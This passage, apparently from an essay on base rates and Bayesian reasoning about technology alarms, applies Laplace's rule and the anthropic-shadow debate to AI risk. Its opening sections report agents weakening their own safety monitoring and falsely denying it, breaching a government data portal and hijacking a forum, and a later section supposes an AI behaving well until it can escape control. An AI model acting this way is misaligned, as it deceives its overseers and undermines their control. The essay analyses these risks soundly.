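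OpenAI has published more incidents, but without a comparable total. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first batch under a new disclosure framework, including one that involved removing an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes cases involving financial, medical and government data, which brought the number of published incidents to 19 in October. OpenAI rated two of the new ones critical, but had not found or disclosed them until months later. *Information Age* (2026) reported that in one of the year's incidents an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

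Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The company chose these 19 cases and left at least one out. According to *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026), Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. The true number of incidents is therefore probably higher than 19. The 19 incidents also don't show typical behaviour, because the models completed an enormous number of tasks that nobody wrote a report about.

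Smaller faults are more common, and researchers disagree about how to interpret them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems are getting better at making their work look good faster than they are getting better at doing it, especially where the work is hard to check. A reader commented under the LessWrong copy that the systems do not plan to cover up their mistakes, generally admit them when asked, and do not scheme to influence the world beyond their task. Another reader replied with counterexamples from published tests. The false denial in OpenAI's October case is also an exception to the claim that the systems admit their mistakes, though one exception is compatible with "generally".

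METR's assessment of what such evidence means for catastrophe is probably the most careful. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. They attributed this mostly to the limits of what the models could do, rather than to safeguards or to training that had made the models trustworthy. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly quick and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing.

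If METR is right, the reassurance will weaken as the models improve. Anthropic's own rating of the risk has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk in summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the rating was "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's second such report.

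Only some past alarms were backed by evidence of this kind. The doctor who expected tunnels to spread smallpox had no cases to point to, while the railway inspectors did and could describe the next collision in advance. Warnings about AI used to resemble the doctor's, but they now look more like the inspectors' reports, because people have recorded AI systems ignoring limits, hiding what they did and weakening supervision. The AI and railway cases still differ in how much harm has already happened. By the time of the Armagh accident, trains had killed many people in the way the inspectors described, while no AI system has yet caused the kind of disaster that people who fear loss of control have in mind.

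### Rules for choosing a class

Statistical methods can't determine which class of past cases to use, so people have proposed rules to limit bias in the choice. One is to fix the class before looking at how its cases turned out, as Mazur did by borrowing Lawless's list. This is hard to do with famous cases such as the railway, whose outcomes are already well known. The rule also doesn't determine which class to fix. Someone could commit in advance to all predictions of the end of the world and score them correctly, but that class would still have little bearing on AI.

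Another approach is to use several reference classes and see whether they agree. As a good example, Kokotajlo cites Tom Davidson, a researcher who used data on four reference classes to estimate when AI might transform the economy. If very different classes give similar answers, the choice of class matters less. If they don't, some people take an average, but the average depends on how they divided up the past. Suppose three classes give risks of 0, 10 and 50 percent, which average 20. If someone splits the first class into two, such as radio scares and television scares, the average of the four classes falls to 15, although nobody has learned anything new. For AI the classes disagree widely, so an average would mostly reflect who drew up the list.

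The most helpful rule is to prefer past cases that share causes with the new one. It excludes the chickens of Wabash and explains why the comparison with gorillas keeps coming up. But judging which causes matter requires understanding how AI systems work, which the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone who believes that AI is a tool will compare it with electricity, while someone who believes that it will have goals of its own will compare it with humans. The rule therefore doesn't settle the dispute over which cases to use, but it does shift the argument to a question that experiments can inform, such as whether models resist correction when they have the chance.

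Comparison with past cases works much better for one fear at a time than for AI as a whole. Worries about jobs can be compared with the old worries about machinery that Mokyr and his co-authors traced. Chatbots for teenagers can be compared with radio and comic books. The use of AI to make a biological weapon can be compared with the record of laboratories and germ warfare programmes. For loss of control, no set of past cases meets Kokotajlo's standard of a large sample and a close likeness, so anyone who quotes a base rate for it is offering an analogy.

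## How far a record of false alarms can lower a probability

Suppose somebody did assemble a fair list of past alarms, and everyone agreed that the new alarm belonged on it. Say the list has 50 entries and disaster followed none of them. Zero is a poor estimate for the next alarm, because on that reasoning a single false alarm would already prove that nothing can go wrong. The classic way to get a better number is Laplace's rule of succession:

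probability that the next alarm is right = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Here *n* is the number of past alarms and *s* is the number that came true. If none of 50 alarms came true, the rule gives 1/52, or about 2 percent. If three did, it gives 4/52, or about 8 percent. In effect, the rule adds two imaginary alarms to the list, one that came true and one that did not.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the rule by supposing that every value of the unknown chance from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely, then working out how strongly the record supported each one. His famous example, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 translation), is the sunrise. Taking history to have begun 5,000 years earlier, he counted 1,826,213 sunrises in a row and put the odds of another the next day at 1,826,214 to one. He added at once that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who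 understands what regulates the days, though people have mocked him for the example ever since.

*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts that other early users of such calculations had the same reservation. The English logician Augustus De Morgan called the rule's probabilities "merely minima" that other knowledge could raise. For alarms, this means that 2 percent is a reasonable estimate for somebody who knows only the record.

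The 2 percent also applies to only one alarm. Under the rule, after *n* false alarms, the chance that the next *z* are all false is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *z* + 1). After 50 false alarms, the chance that the next ten are all false is 51/61, or 84 percent. A society that ignores all ten therefore has about a one in six chance of ignoring at least one real alarm.

### "They are always wrong"

Some people believe that such alarms are always wrong, and would find even 2 percent too high. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a rule that allows for this possibility. The rule, which the British scientist proposed in 1932, sets aside part of the initial probability for the hypothesis that a pattern has no exceptions. If we start with a 50 percent chance that alarms of this kind are always false, then after 50 false alarms the chance that the next one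 is right is 1/52², or about 0.04 percent.

This result depends heavily on the starting point. If we start with only a 1 percent chance that such alarms are always false, the answer is about 1.3 percent, not far from Laplace's. One real disaster among the 50 alarms would also rule out the hypothesis that they are always false. Haldane's method would then give the same answer as Laplace's, 2/52 or nearly 4 percent, about a hundred times Haldane's original figure. Anyone who uses the lower figure therefore has to justify leaving asbestos and leaded petrol out of the class of alarms.

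The record has much less effect on people who started with a low estimate. Laplace's rule starts at 50 percent, so 50 false alarms cut its estimate by a factor of 26. Someone who starts at about 1 percent might end at about 0.7 percent. If one alarm in ten were right, a run of 50 false ones would have a probability of about 0.5 percent. If one in 100 were right, the probability would be about 60 percent. A list of 50 false alarms is therefore good evidence against the view that many alarms come true, but it hardly helps distinguish a rate of one in 100 from zero.

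### When the rule applies

Laplace's rule assumes that every alarm on the list has the same unknown chance of being right, and that the cases are independent once we know that chance. The philosopher John Norton points out that Laplace assumed independence for sunrises. Laplace also explained that the method fails if we change the coin at each throw. The past can then shed no light on the future, he wrote, and it would be absurd to take account of it.

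Successive technologies are at least partly like different coins, each with its own chance of disaster. A boiler explosion in 1830 could kill dozens of people, while a mistake with an engineered virus could kill millions. The chance of disaster might also have fallen, since engineers and regulators have learned from earlier accidents. The average for the past two centuries may therefore be a poor guide to the next technology.

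The alarms are also not independent. Worries about novels, radio, comic books and video games came from similar people for similar reasons. If the 50 alarms are five worries repeated ten times each, *n* = 5 is more accurate, which gives a probability of 1/7, or about 14 percent.

The rule can't correct a biased list either. In the earlier example of 100 warnings, it would give a probability of 3.6 percent for the collector's list and 21 percent for the full record. And if people acted on some of the past alarms, the record partly reflects their precautions and may be a bad guide to what happens without them.

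Zabell cites the statistician R. A. Fisher, who noted that the rule follows mathematically from its assumptions, so these doubts count only against its use in cases that do not satisfy them. For alarms about technology, 2 percent is best treated as a rough starting point.

### Adding specific evidence

Bayes' rule shows how to move from that starting point when we learn something about the new case. It is easiest to use with odds:

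odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

A probability of 2 percent is odds of about 1 to 50. Evidence that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't would raise those odds to 5 to 50, or 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9 percent.

Suppose that 10 of 510 alarms are right, and that fairly good evidence turns up for half of the right alarms and a tenth of the wrong ones. Then 55 alarms have such evidence, and only 5 of them, or about 9 percent, are right. Most alarms with fairly good evidence are still false because false alarms were so common to begin with. Laplace made the same point when he wrote that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs.

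| Odds before | Evidence twice as likely if the danger is real | Five times | Twenty times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1 to 50 (no disasters in 50) | 4% | 9% | 29% |
| 1 to 12 (three disasters in 50) | 14% | 29% | 63% |

Anything we would expect to see more often if the danger were real counts as evidence of the danger. For a chemical, this might be illness among the workers who handle it. For the railways, it was near-collisions of the kind the inspectors had described. For AI, it includes the recorded cases of systems evading their limits.

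People can agree about what happened and still disagree about how strong the evidence is. Suppose an AI system breaks a rule during a test. One person thinks a system with no dangerous tendencies would hardly ever do that, and judges the violation ten times as likely if the danger is real. Another thinks carelessly written software breaks rules very often, and judges it only 1.2 times as likely. If both start from odds of 1 to 50 that the danger is real, the first person arrives at a probability of 17 percent and the second at just over 2 percent. Further tests can narrow this gap, for instance by showing whether the system still breaks the rule when someone clearly explains it.

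It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If ten incidents each made the odds five times higher, together they would raise odds of 1 to 50 to nearly 200,000 to 1. But ten incidents involving similar models in similar tests may all have one harmless cause, in which case the last nine add very little evidence.

Theoretical arguments are also evidence, but long ones are weaker than they look. Laplace calculated that a report passed through twenty witnesses, each right nine times in ten, has less than a one in eight chance of being true at the end. An argument for catastrophe with five steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, is only 33 percent likely to hold throughout. But there may be several routes to the same disaster, so the failure of one argument doesn't remove the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates such routes and discusses which observations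 would strengthen or weaken each step, but it gives no calibrated figures.

### When a low probability still justifies acting

Even if the probability stays at 2 percent, it may be worth doing something. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that. In simple cases, a precaution is worth taking when

probability of the harm > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would avoid

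In 1976, Americans were vaccinated against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Suppose the experts had put the chance of a pandemic at only 2 percent, and that it would have killed 500,000 Americans, somewhat fewer than died in 1918. If the vaccine would have saved half of them, it would have prevented 250,000 deaths in a pandemic. The vaccine itself killed about 30 people through the paralysis it seemed to cause. On these assumptions, vaccination would be expected to save more lives than it took if the chance of a pandemic was above 30 in 250,000, which is about 0.012 percent, or one in 8,000. The experts' 2 percent would have been far above that.

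Congress also voted $135 million for the programme. A 2 percent chance of saving 250,000 people amounts to 5,000 lives saved on average, at about $27,000 per life. On these figures, it would have been reasonable to vaccinate even though the flu never came.

But the government could also have made the vaccine, stored it and used it only if the virus came back. This would have cost nearly as much, but the vaccine would have paralysed nobody unless there was a pandemic. The right comparison is therefore between vaccinating at once and waiting. If the head start would have saved only 1,000 lives in a pandemic, the threshold would have been 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3 percent, and a 2 percent chance would not have justified vaccinating at once. If the virus would have spread much faster than clinics could vaccinate people, the head start would have saved far more lives.

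One objection is that this reasoning lets anyone justify any precaution by describing a terrible enough outcome, because the threshold shrinks towards zero as the loss grows. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued in this way that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a good reason to believe in God. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson notes in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that various decision theories imply that it is better to wager any finite amount of value on a tiny probability of something greater. Most people find that absurd. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten accepts that reasoning about tiny probabilities becomes Pascalian at some point, but says that nobody has a good theory of where that point is.

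The objection is strongest against made-up probabilities. Someone who invents a one in a trillion chance of doom has no more reason to fear doing too little than to fear that the precaution will cause the doom. But 2 percent is an ordinary probability, and if it comes from a real record, acting on it is no stranger than buying insurance.

The objection also applies less to precautions that sacrifice little than to those that sacrifice a lot. Some people worried that particle colliders might create something that would destroy the Earth. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), a paper on extinction risk, argues that even a remote chance of such a loss deserves close scrutiny. Physicists studied the risk and then ran the colliders. Justifying a permanent ban would have required a much higher probability of disaster, because humanity would have lost whatever the experiments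 discovered. Precautions can also do serious harm, as the forced sterilisations in India did.

One can also dispute the size of the loss. People who think extinction is overwhelmingly important often count all the generations who would never live. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that such calculations commonly go wrong, for example by ignoring the other risks that would remain. If humanity faced a 10 percent chance of extinction in every century, surviving this one would give it about ten more on average, rather than millions of years. Thorstad concludes that reducing the risk is worth substantially less than the leading estimates. But even if we ignore future generations, extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, and a 2 percent chance of that is 160 million deaths on average.

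### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

The physicists who studied colliders could rely on a record of cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, some with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying either. Ćirković and his co-authors argue that this record should not reassure us. If a cosmic ray had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so anyone who looks at the record must find that the Earth survived. They call the unobservable part of history the "anthropic shadow", where "anthropic" refers to effects that depend on the existence of observers.

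The simplest model from Ćirković and colleagues concerns a huge volcanic eruption. Suppose such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Of 200 planets like ours, 100 have no eruption and 100 have one, and people survive on 10 of those. Of the 110 planets that still have people, only 10 have an eruption in their past, or one in 11. The true chance is one in two, which is 5.5 times higher. The gap grows as the eruption becomes deadlier, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history of the chance of events that would certainly kill everyone.

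Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we could not have had different evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have found the Earth dead, but she sees that it has survived for a very long time and reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything Jill knows about the Earth's history. The only difference is that he is Jack, and being Jack is not evidence about volcanoes, so he should conclude the same.

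According to Thomas, the factor of 5.5 compares the true chance, taken as known, with the record that survivors will typically see. But we know the record and want to find the chance, so we also have to take into account the fact that we survived, which is more likely if eruptions are rare.

Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets and 1,000 dangerous ones, and that on each dangerous planet there is a 50 percent chance every million years that everyone dies. After ten million years, all the safe planets still have people, but only about one dangerous planet does. Every survivor has a clean record, and nearly all of them are right to feel reassured by it. The people on the one dangerous planet are wrong, but bad luck can mislead anyone who relies on evidence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that Bayesian methods have never guaranteed a good answer for every possible set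 of data.

Others had already made similar criticisms. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on an effective altruism forum, accepts that survivors' estimates will be biased on average, but argues that survivors should not adjust for the bias. A comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* gives a simple version of the argument. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads, there is a fixed chance that they paint a blue tile red. If the tile is still blue at the end, there were probably fewer heads than usual. But anyone who has counted the heads can estimate the coin's bias from the count, and the tile's colour adds no further information.

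Some researchers still defend the anthropic shadow. *A Pin and a Balloon* suggests that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an over-inflated balloon. Thomas acknowledges that his own analysis depends on disputed choices about how to reason from one's own existence. Even so, his case is more persuasive, because it is hard to say what Jill knows about the Earth that Jack doesn't.

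For some dangers the choice of method makes little difference. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) tried to avoid the shadow by using the ages of planets. If catastrophes that sterilise planets were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. The paper concluded that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. Thomas calculates that at 95 percent confidence this method puts the average interval at 2.5 billion years or more, while counting the years without a catastrophe gives 4.5 billion.

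If Thomas is right, failed predictions of the end of the world are not weaker evidence just because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. But a record without a catastrophe is reassuring only about dangers that existed while people were compiling it, and AI did not exist for nearly all of human history.

Smaller disasters are more informative because they leave survivors. Scientists can use the craters of small asteroids to estimate how often large ones strike, although Ćirković and his co-authors think it is unclear where to start the extrapolation. If AI were likely to cause extinction, we might expect lesser accidents first, in which systems did serious damage before people regained control. Years of very capable AI without such accidents would be evidence of safety, while a rising number of accidents would suggest danger.

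This works only if small and large disasters have the same causes. A capable AI system whose goal was to escape human control might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, in which case there would be no small accidents to learn from. The feared collider disaster had no smaller version.

### What a base rate does establish

The argument from past fears is a good answer to someone who predicts that a new technology will bring disaster and whose only reason is that many people are worried. If people worry about harmless technologies as often as about harmful ones, their worry is not evidence, and the odds stay at 1 to 50. Mazur's study of health alarms supports this, since heavily publicised warnings were no more likely to be right than ones that got little publicity. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent has to give other evidence.

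A strong feeling that this time is different does not show that it is. Many people who raised false alarms had the same feeling, and Paul Ehrlich was as sure of famine as anyone is of disaster from AI. Confidence is evidence only if people who turn out to be right are more confident than those who turn out to be wrong.

The base rate also helps people decide which alarms to examine first. A government can't investigate every alarm at length, so officials can reasonably ask for a mechanism, a measurement or an actual case before they spend much money. They can fairly ask the same of anyone who warns about AI, and some of those people can provide it.

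Listing the old fears again does not answer a specific finding that suggests danger. The record of those fears has already lowered the odds to 1 to 50, so using it against the finding counts it twice. The finding then raises the odds by as much as its strength warrants. A sceptic has to dispute the finding itself, for example by showing that it would have turned up even if there were no danger.
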